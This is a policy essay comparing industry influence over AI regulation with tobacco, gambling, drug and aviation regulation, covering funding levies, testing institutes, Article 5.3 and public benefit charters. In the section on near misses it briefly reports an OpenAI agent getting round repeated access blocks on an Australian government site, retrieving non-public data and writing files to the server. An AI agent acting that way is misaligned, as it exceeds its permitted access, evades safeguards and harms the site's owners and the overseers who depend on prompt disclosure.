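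### Journal bans on tobacco-funded research

Some medical journals refuse research funded by the tobacco industry. The BMJ Group, a medical publisher, banned such research from a minority of its journals in 2013. In 2024 it extended the ban to every type of article and to authors with personal financial ties to tobacco companies or their subsidiaries.

Few other publishers have followed. When The BMJ and a group of investigative journalists checked 40 leading journals, only eight had a ban. Six of these were in respiratory medicine, one was in cancer research and one was in general medicine, while no cardiology journal had a ban. They also found hundreds of links between medical research and tobacco companies' drug and health technology subsidiaries. Editors who wanted to enforce a ban often could not tell where the money came from.

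A ban deprives companies of a respected journal's approval and spares editors from judging studies that may be technically sound but designed to distract. But it also rejects good studies along with bad ones. Researchers can still publish elsewhere, and there is little evidence on whether bans make doctors' or officials' beliefs more accurate.

No major AI conference or journal has a comparable ban on developer-funded work, and adopting one would be a mistake. Developers' own test results are often the only detailed ones for a new model, and if journals refused them, companies would probably publish them on their own websites without outside review. Editors could instead require authors to declare payments and free computing power, and to state whether a company could have stopped publication.

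### Levies that industry does not control

A levy takes research money from an industry without letting the industry choose the researchers. Italy requires drug companies to contribute 5% of what they spend on promotion each year, according to *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* reports that the money pays for tests of drugs' safety and effectiveness.

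Britain introduced a gambling levy in April 2025. Before then, gambling companies chose which research and treatment charities to fund. Now online operators pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and most other operators pay between 0.1% and 0.5%. The levy has raised just under £120 million this year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

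Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. The dispute over its first large grant shows that a levy alone does not remove industry influence. The call for proposals required researchers to form partnerships outside universities and listed industry as one option. Campaigners objected, and UKRI revised the call seven times, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025). UKRI made clear that researchers did not have to work with gambling companies and could do so only for a limited time and a specific purpose.

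Some academics wanted to go further and exclude researchers who had taken money from industry-funded charities. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist, called a five-year wait after such funding good practice. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, replied that this would bar nearly every established researcher in the field. Both had a point, because a field that has relied on industry money for decades has few experts who never took it, and those who did may still ask the questions that industry liked.

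The research centre that won the funding opened in 2026 and describes itself as free of industry involvement (UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*). It will be years before anyone can compare its findings with those of the old system.

AI research still relies on the kind of voluntary funding that Britain abandoned for gambling research. In 2023, for example, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in creating a $10 million AI Safety Fund. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would raise twice that every year, and the developer could not withdraw the money after an embarrassing result. McAlaney's objection would apply here too, because so many computer scientists have had company funding. A funder could admit them but bar them from judging any company that had paid them in the previous few years.

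### A warning from drug regulation

Governments could fund an AI regulator in the same way, by charging the companies it regulates. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA a fee when they apply for approval, and in return the agency accepts deadlines for its reviews. It renegotiates its targets with the industry every five years. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

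The fees sped up drug approval. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000.

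The deadlines had a worse effect. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist whose standard for proving capture appears earlier, and his colleagues, found that FDA approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter's team found the same pattern in a 2012 follow-up.

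These studies suggest that the extra money probably did more good than harm, and that the danger came from the conditions attached to it. For the first ten years, for example, the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI regulator could charge fees without negotiating its deadlines or priorities with developers.

An AI regulator should also avoid charging for each test. *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion* compares six ways to fund the regulation of drug advertising and warns that a fee for each advertisement may bring regulator and industry too close. If an AI regulator earned money from each test, it would have a reason to please the companies it tests. A yearly charge based on revenue avoids this problem. New York's AI office belongs to the state's financial regulator, which normally covers its costs by charging the companies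 it supervises.

### Who tests AI models now

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models for their governments. Taxpayers fund their basic budgets, but both depend on developers for access to the models. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading companies had not let the British institute test models before release, despite earlier promises. Access improved later that year, when the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies still provided it by agreement.

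The institutes' staff follow general civil service rules. In the United States, it is a crime for an official without a waiver to work on a matter that affects their own finances. Fooks and colleagues found a similar pattern for tobacco, where most protection came from rules written for other purposes. General rules may work less well for AI. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices review AI conflicts of interest less rigorously because they know too little about the industry and its jobs.

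The British institute also takes company money for some research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of its Alignment Project, a £15 million fund launched in 2025. The money may pay for excellent work, but the institute tests Anthropic's models. Article 5.3 would forbid the equivalent arrangement with a tobacco company.

Private evaluators vary more in their financial ties to developers. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Other testers work for developers on commercial contracts. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a tester with one large client is more concerning than one with several competing clients, although a tester with many clients could still favour the industry as a whole.

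Control over publication can matter as much as payment. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 because the company had shared sensitive information. This disclosure let readers take the approval requirement into account. A less visible problem, according to Wei and colleagues, is that auditors and developers attend the same events and may come to think alike.

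### Applying Article 5.3 to a testing institute

Consider a government institute that tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities. It gets access through voluntary agreements and reports to ministers, who can delay a release. Here is what each of the eight groups of recommendations would mean for it:

| Article 5.3 recommendation | At the institute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Teach people about the product's harm and the industry's tactics | Staff learn how companies lobby, and describe risks only as far as tests support them | Needs altering |
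| 2. Limit contact and disclose it | Staff discuss only the test, and publish a record of meetings after the model's release | Needs altering |
| 3. Refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements | The institute ends its voluntary access agreements | Stops the testing, unless a law compels access |
| 4. Avoid conflicts of interest | Staff declare past jobs, sell shares in developers and refuse gifts; no developer's employee sits on the board | Unchanged, except that free model access can't count as a gift |
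| 5. Require accurate information | Developers hand over their own test results and face penalties for false ones | Unchanged, but needs a law |
| 6. Reject "socially responsible" activities | The institute refuses company donations, but developers may publicise safety work | Needs altering |
| 7. Give no privileges | No developer gets an easier test or a private promise of a good result | Unchanged |
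| 8. Treat state-owned companies alike | A government's own model faces the same test | Unchanged |

The second recommendation needs altering because the guidelines favour public meetings, and a tester who has found a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon should not discuss it at a public hearing. The institute could instead publish the date, subject and participants of each meeting, and release its findings once the developer has fixed the problem. This would be more than British departments now publish about their meetings on tobacco.

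The sixth recommendation would do damage if a government copied it word for word. The WHO FCTC guidelines advise governments to stop tobacco companies from publicising their good works. Applied to AI, that could prevent a developer from announcing that it had found and repaired a dangerous flaw. The institute needs only the other half of the recommendation, to refuse the industry's money and not endorse its campaigns.

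The third causes the most trouble. While access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a critical report can delay access to its next model or allow less time to test it. This gives the institute a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody makes a threat. But if the institute refused to sign agreements, it would have nothing to test.

A law could solve this by requiring developers to give the institute each new model, for example 30 days before release, and the technical help needed to test it. The developer would lose its power to punish the institute, which would no longer need a partnership. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine providers that refuse. However, the Act applies mainly to models offered on the European market, so it does not clearly cover one still in development.

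### Expertise without a vote

The usual objection to excluding industry, that it also excludes the people who know most, is a serious concern for AI. Wei and colleagues warn that limits on moves between government and industry can deprive governments of technical talent and knowledge of new developments. A regulator that understands little about AI may write a rule that burdens developers without making anyone safer.

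But a government can obtain a company's knowledge without letting the company help decide. Drug companies must submit their trial data to the FDA and may present their case to its advisers, but they do not vote on their own drugs. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* similarly argues that governments should develop policy without the affected companies, but may consult them later when they need to know how a rule will work in practice.

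This answer works better for facts than for judgement. A law can force a developer to hand over test results, but officials must know which results to ask for, and much of what an experienced engineer knows is not written down. The institute therefore needs former developer staff. Article 5.3 allows this, since its guidelines call for people to declare past industry jobs but don't exclude those who held them. The requirement to sell their shares may be harder to meet, because shares in a privately held developer can't always be sold quickly.

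Strict separation from industry can also start too early. If officials draft a rule on testing without consulting any developer, they may learn only during implementation that the test can't measure what they want. A public request for technical comments, open to developers and their critics, would catch such errors and leave a record of who asked for what.

### Two sets of remedies for AI

Wei and colleagues mainly want to make governments less dependent on companies. They recommend more technical staff, better pay for regulators, public computing facilities, and non-industry funding for academics and auditors. They also suggest appointing public advocates and giving outsiders a say before bills are drafted. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, while another considered existing US disclosure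 laws effective.

Birhane and colleagues trust governments less because they see officials as taking part in capture. Drawing on work about tobacco, they support separating public from private interests and setting binding rules on contact between government and industry. They also want independent audits and declarations of conflicts of interest in rule-making and at academic conferences. Because captured governments are unlikely to adopt such rules on their own, Birhane and colleagues turn to lawsuits, investigative journalism, labour movements and public campaigns.

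| Problem | Wei and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Government depends on companies' knowledge | Hire experts and build public computing facilities | Commission independent audits |
| Private contact with officials | Disclose it, but expect little | Bind it with rules |
| Researchers depend on company money | Fund them from other sources | Protect research from industry influence and declare conflicts |
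| Government does not want to act | Strengthen watchdogs and civil society | Organise public pressure |

Wei and colleagues' remedies would help the testing institute more directly, because a rule on meetings does little for officials who can't tell whether a developer's explanation is true. But their plan is expensive, and developers can outbid governments for the best engineers. Birhane and colleagues' contact rules cost almost nothing, but the tobacco record suggests that governments will apply them inconsistently.

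The evidence for public campaigns is mixed. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2021 campaign that helped persuade the US government to support waiving patent rules for COVID-19 medical technologies, and research showing that climate activism can shift public opinion. They also concede that campaigns against tobacco, oil and drug companies have often fallen short. Still, only a legislature can give the institute a legal right to test models that developers would prefer to keep private, and a campaign could help win that right, which more staff alone can't do.

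## Where the comparison with tobacco and other health-harming industries fails

In July 2026 the BMJ published *Artificial intelligence as a new commercial determinant of health* (Bavli, Lexchin and colleagues, 2026), whose title puts AI in the same class as tobacco, alcohol and processed food. Researchers in the field apply this term to any business that affects health, so applying it to AI is a weak claim. Comparing AI with tobacco is a stronger claim, because it implies that AI developers will behave as cigarette companies did and that similar protections will work against them.

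### The case for the comparison

The comparison is strongest when it rests on incentives, because it then holds even if AI is less deadly than smoking. A company that profits from a product and doesn't pay for the harm it causes gains from weak rules, whatever it sells. In Britain, for example, alcohol companies fought a minimum price for their products by lobbying, working through think tanks and trying to shape the evidence, according to *Tobacco, Alcohol, and Processed Food Industries* (2016).

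Differences between industries may also shrink over time. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?* attributes some of the differences between alcohol and tobacco companies to the policies they faced, and suggests that alcohol companies may act more like tobacco companies as the threat of regulation grows. If so, AI developers may seem more cooperative than cigarette companies only because AI laws are new and mild.

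Writing in the BMJ, Ilona Kickbusch argued that two court verdicts against Meta in 2026 strengthened the comparison with tobacco, which she called structural and no longer just rhetorical. One jury awarded damages to the family of a child harmed by a platform's addictive design, and another, in New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence of harm was too weak, which is the cigarette companies' old defence. These cases concern social media rather than general-purpose AI, though Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, are in both businesses.

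McHardy (2021), in *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, draws the broadest conclusion, calling the tobacco treaty the obvious model for countering harmful commercial influence "across all sectors and industries". AI differs from tobacco in at least six ways that bear on that claim.

### A useful product

No amount of smoking is safe, and a government could close the cigarette industry without depriving anyone of a medicine or a tool. General-purpose AI models, by contrast, help people write software, translate documents and make sense of medical advice. The guidelines to Article 5.3 are based on the premise that the tobacco industry and public health are in irreconcilable conflict. That premise is hard to apply to a company whose customers benefit from its product.

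Health researchers have two replies. *Political Economy and Research Silos* points out that no company or industry is wholly harmful, so even tobacco is less simple than it looks, and raises the question of how to measure a company's net effect on health. In *Conceptualising commercial entities in public health*, Lacy-Nichols, Nandi and colleagues (2023) argue that a company's beneficial products should not count as compensation for its harmful ones.

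The second reply is right about a company's duties. A developer whose model helps to discover an antibiotic should still have to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. But a government deciding how strict to make a rule has to count the benefits that the rule would delay. The public loses 60 days of use when a rule delays a useful model by that long, but loses nothing when a new cigarette brand is delayed.

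AI's usefulness changes the remedy for industry influence more than it reduces the worry about it. Tobacco policy aims to shrink the industry, whereas AI policy can aim to make companies careful. When AI companies claim that a rule will stifle innovation, officials can't dismiss the claim as they reasonably might with cigarettes, because it will sometimes be true.

### Forecasts instead of death counts

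Researchers can estimate how many people tobacco kills, but the most serious harms from AI are only predicted, so it is much harder to show that a company left the public worse off by weakening a rule.

Suppose that weakening a law raises the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 0.10% to 0.11%. The expected toll rises by 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100 deaths a year. Under either version of the law, about 99 decades in 100 would pass without a disaster, so death records would be too sparse to show which version was better. Nobody knows the two percentages either, whereas the researchers who studied England's salt pledges had urine samples to measure salt intake.

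An accusation against a company is harder to prove when it rests on a forecast of harm, but that is no reason to worry less. Cigarette companies found their position harder to defend as deaths accumulated, while an AI developer can dispute a forecast for as long as nothing goes wrong. The forecast may also be wrong, so anyone who says that a cut to SB 53 endangered the public should be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

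Near misses can be counted in the meantime. *Physicians for AI Safety*, which Armitage (2026) wrote with two other doctors, describes one in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got round repeated blocks on a government statistics site, retrieved some non-public information and wrote files to the server. It apparently reached no personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident in August and told the responsible agency on 10 September by emailing a public inbox.

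That was 84 days after the intrusion. If a reporting law cut such delays to three days, researchers could measure the improvement even though nobody had died. They could also measure how much the delays grew if lobbying removed the duty to report. These measurements would be better evidence than a guess about the probability of catastrophe, though they would not show how many lives the rule saved.

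### Who can test the product

In the Australian case, the government learned of the intrusion from the developer. Tobacco regulators depend less on companies for information because they can buy cigarettes and test them, as the Dutch institute RIVM did.

Outsiders can test some AI in the same way. They can pay for access to a released chatbot, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and run it on their own computers. But they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, and to read the logs of what the developer's agents have done. They may also need help from the developer's engineers, because a clumsy test can miss a dangerous ability.

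Tobacco companies also influenced the official smoking test, but RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, could correct for the test's faults. A tester can't correct for faults in an AI test without access to the model.

Developers control access, so this difference gives more reason to worry about their influence. It also makes a legal right of access more important for AI than it was for tobacco.

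AI developers have another source of influence that cigarette companies lacked, because governments use their products. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of its chatbot for $1. An official could now use a developer's model to summarise public comments on a rule that would bind that developer. There is no evidence that any model has slanted such a summary, and an agency could easily check by giving the same comments to a competitor's model.

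### Companies that argue with each other

The big American cigarette companies mostly held to a common public position from 1953 until the late 1990s, but AI developers have never had one. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing super PACs, and Meta refused to sign a European code that most of its rivals accepted.

Disagreements between AI companies help legislators, who usually struggle to find anyone outside a company with the knowledge to challenge its technical claims. When OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity as a measure for limiting AI, a co-founder of Anthropic published detailed objections within two weeks. Industry influence is therefore less worrying on questions where the companies' interests diverge.

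Divisions among AI companies give no protection where their interests coincide. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House and Anthropic's leaked bill would both have overridden state safety laws, although Anthropic later said it would revise the bill's wording. A divided industry can also still win. South Africa's juice and fizzy drink producers wanted different things from the sugar tax, and the government still cut the rate.

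### Governments that want the industry to grow

Many governments want more AI, for economic growth and for defence, whereas health ministries rarely want people to smoke more. Lacy-Nichols, Jones and Cullerton expect governments to be reluctant to monitor industries that bring in tax and jobs, such as mining and farming in Australia. With AI, governments also have a military motive. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

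Governments sometimes press AI companies to loosen their own safety limits, which has no obvious parallel in tobacco regulation. In early 2026 the department pressed Anthropic to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

Still, governments and the tobacco industry are not always on opposite sides. China's government owns the world's largest cigarette maker, and Japan's finance ministry holds more than a third of Japan Tobacco. The arms industry may be a closer parallel to AI, since governments are its main customers and often promote it abroad. The BMJ published two analyses of arms companies in September 2025, one of which called the industry a commercial determinant of health.

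The state's interest in AI makes weak rules more likely, but also makes them harder to blame on companies. If a minister already wanted faster AI development, a developer's lobbying may have changed nothing.

The remedy has to change too, because separating officials from companies does little when both want the same thing. *The Pitfalls of Ascribing Moral Agency to Corporations*, a paper on food policy, argues for holding governments accountable for regulation instead of expecting companies to act as moral agents. Lacy-Nichols, Jones and Cullerton suggest that governments pay independent groups to monitor corporate influence, since officials may not want to expose their own conflicts of interest. A government could cut that funding, so the groups would need grants that last longer than one parliament.

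### Public-benefit charters and Anthropic's listing

Cigarette companies, apart from the state-owned ones, are ordinary businesses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI's commercial arm, which a nonprofit foundation controls, has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Friel, Collin and colleagues (2023), in the last paper of the *Lancet* series, include business models with social goals among the remedies for commercial harm to health.

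The legal duty is weak, however. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Courts will accept a decision by informed and disinterested directors as long as some person of sound judgement would have approved it. Shareholders can also vote to give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI dropped its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024, as CNBC reported a year later.

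Lacy-Nichols and colleagues are similarly cautious about B Corporations, which a nonprofit certifies for balancing profit and purpose. They want more research on whether such companies behave differently.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. The listing makes the charter easier to enforce. In an unlisted Delaware company, shareholders can sue over the public benefit duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares, which would have been worth $35 billion at Anthropic's first-day value of roughly $1.75 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. At the offer price of $83, a charity could have qualified to sue with about 24,100 shares, though the court would still have been inclined to defer to the directors.

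The listing also requires Anthropic to publish quarterly accounts and describe the main risks to its business, and the company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about them. Officials and researchers who own its shares will be able to sell them more easily once any restrictions on early shareholders expire, but many more officials can now buy them. Members of Congress must report such trades within 45 days, which at least makes this conflict of interest visible.

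The main danger is pressure to meet investors' expectations. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates at American workplaces were higher when the company that owned them just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than when it missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to a target probably cut safety spending or pushed staff harder. Similarly, an AI developer that needs a new model to meet its quarterly target could be tempted to shorten testing.

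Anthropic has another protection, a Long-Term Benefit Trust that it designed to choose most of its directors. The trustees own no shares in the company. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's strength therefore depends partly on who holds the voting shares, and a stock market listing makes it easier for those shares to change hands.

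The charter slightly reduces the concern about industry influence, because it lets directors turn down profit without breaking their duty to shareholders, though it doesn't require them to. The stock market listing gives outsiders better information, but it also gives the company more reason to resist a rule that would slow its sales.

### The objection that researchers generalise from tobacco

Some public health researchers think their field relies too heavily on the example of tobacco. Lacy-Nichols and colleagues complain that it has focused on multinationals selling a few unhealthy products while using words such as "industry" as if all companies were alike. *Advancing public health policy making through research on the political strategies*, a paper on alcohol companies, finds little systematic study of tactics across industries.

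Choosing familiar industries to study also affects which corporate practices researchers look for. *National Public Health Surveillance of Corporations in Key Unhealthy Commodity Industries* compares 14 frameworks for monitoring companies and acknowledges that a system based on research into tobacco, alcohol and food may miss what other industries do. Thirteen of the frameworks covered corporate social responsibility, but only one covered foreign aid with commercial conditions. Someone who started from these frameworks to monitor AI developers might not think to record cheap chatbots for government or free computing power for academics.

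Even the three classic industries, tobacco, alcohol and food, don't look identical. *Can public health reconcile profits and pandemics?* (2017) reports a survey of 335 people. Respondents were about equally aware of evidence of lobbying and public relations by all three industries. For lawsuits, trade agreements and intimidation, about twice as many knew of evidence against tobacco companies as against alcohol or food companies. Some of that gap may exist because the tobacco archive revealed conduct that remains undocumented in the other industries.

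In *The Playbook*, a harsher critique from outside the field, Snowdon (2025) argues that any industry would use these tactics under similar political pressure, and that public health groups use nearly all of them too. The book's publisher, the Institute of Economic Affairs, is a British free-market think tank that has accepted money from British American Tobacco. That funding is a reason to check the argument but not to ignore it.

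Snowdon is largely right about the tactics. A cancer charity also lobbies ministers, commissions research and forms coalitions. But using similar tactics doesn't mean the two sides have equal resources, are equally honest or stand to gain in the same way. Snowdon's objection is a good reason to stop treating lobbying as proof of bad intent, and to ask what a particular company wants and how much power it has to get it.

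### Telling two developers apart

Lacy-Nichols and colleagues offer a framework for doing that. They sort the facts about a company into its practices, its portfolio of products, its resources, its organisation and its transparency. Practices and products indicate whether it is likely to do good or harm, and resources indicate how much. Organisation and transparency show who could hold it to account. Here is how two very different AI developers compare:

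| Category | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Political practices | Endorsed SB 53 and signed the EU's Code; circulated a weaker federal bill | Opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the Code |
| Scientific practices | Publishes some damaging findings about its own models | Employees accuse it of hiding research on risks to children, which it disputes |
| Portfolio | AI models and services built on them | Mostly advertising on social media; also AI models |
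| Resources for influence | $1.97 million in federal lobbying, April to June 2026; $40 million to Public First | Nearly $6 million in federal lobbying in the same months; $65 million to state committees |
| Organisation | Public benefit corporation with a trust designed to choose most directors | Ordinary corporation; Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes |
| Financial transparency | Listed company since November 2026 | Listed company since 2012 |

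Judged by practices and organisation, Anthropic looks like the safer adviser for a government writing rules on advanced models. Judged by portfolio, Meta looks safer, because a law that delays new models would affect nearly everything Anthropic sells, while Meta earned about 98% of its 2024 revenue from advertising and could absorb the delay more easily. A law on children's use of social media would instead affect Meta's main business.

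An official might therefore accept technical evidence on model testing from both companies but give neither a vote, and be especially careful with Anthropic's estimates of what a delay would cost. Lacy-Nichols and colleagues likewise advise against commercial involvement in setting the agenda and developing policy, but see more room for it in carrying policy out.

The framework has a weakness for this purpose because its designers treat political, scientific and reputational activity as optional for a company, and therefore as a possible sign that it has something harmful to protect. By that standard, a developer that publishes safety research and campaigns for regulation looks more suspicious than one that does neither. The categories also have no weights, so two officials could fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions. The framework works best as a list of things to find out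 before a meeting.

### Drugs, aircraft and infant formula

Other industries resemble AI more closely than tobacco does on particular questions:

| Industry | Question it helps with | Where the parallel breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | How might a company hide what it knows and delay a law? | The product has no benefit to protect |
| Drugs | Who should have to prove that a product is safe? | A drug has a stated use and dose; a general-purpose model has neither |
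| Aviation | What happens when a regulator relies on company engineers? | Crashes are visible, and investigators can usually find the cause |
| Infant formula | How can a government restrict promotion of a product that some people need? | Researchers can compare formula with breast milk |

Drug regulation is the best guide to the burden of proof. Like an AI developer, a drug company makes a useful product and runs most of the tests on it. The FDA can inspect the test data and refuse approval if the data are inadequate, though it doesn't repeat the trials itself. Research on the commercial determinants of health has surprisingly rarely applied that term to drug companies. In the German research that Sell and colleagues reviewed, drug companies' marketing and scientific practices were two of the three largest clusters of articles, but none of the 15 articles that used the term "commercial determinants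 of health" applied it to drug companies.

Aviation shows the danger of relying on a company's own experts. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees check aircraft on its behalf. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a House committee reported in 2020 on an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees in this role who answered the survey, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure". Congress then made it illegal for managers to interfere with these employees' work. An AI law that let developers' staff certify models for the government would need the same protection from the start.

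Infant formula is the most useful comparison for marketing and for gifts to experts. Some babies need formula, so WHO's 1981 code on breast-milk substitutes allows its sale. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give mothers free samples, or offer health workers inducements to promote it. The United States cast the only vote against the code, which suggests that a government may defend an industry abroad even when its product is for babies. A similar AI code could let developers sell computing power to universities but bar them from giving it free to the academics who advise regulators.
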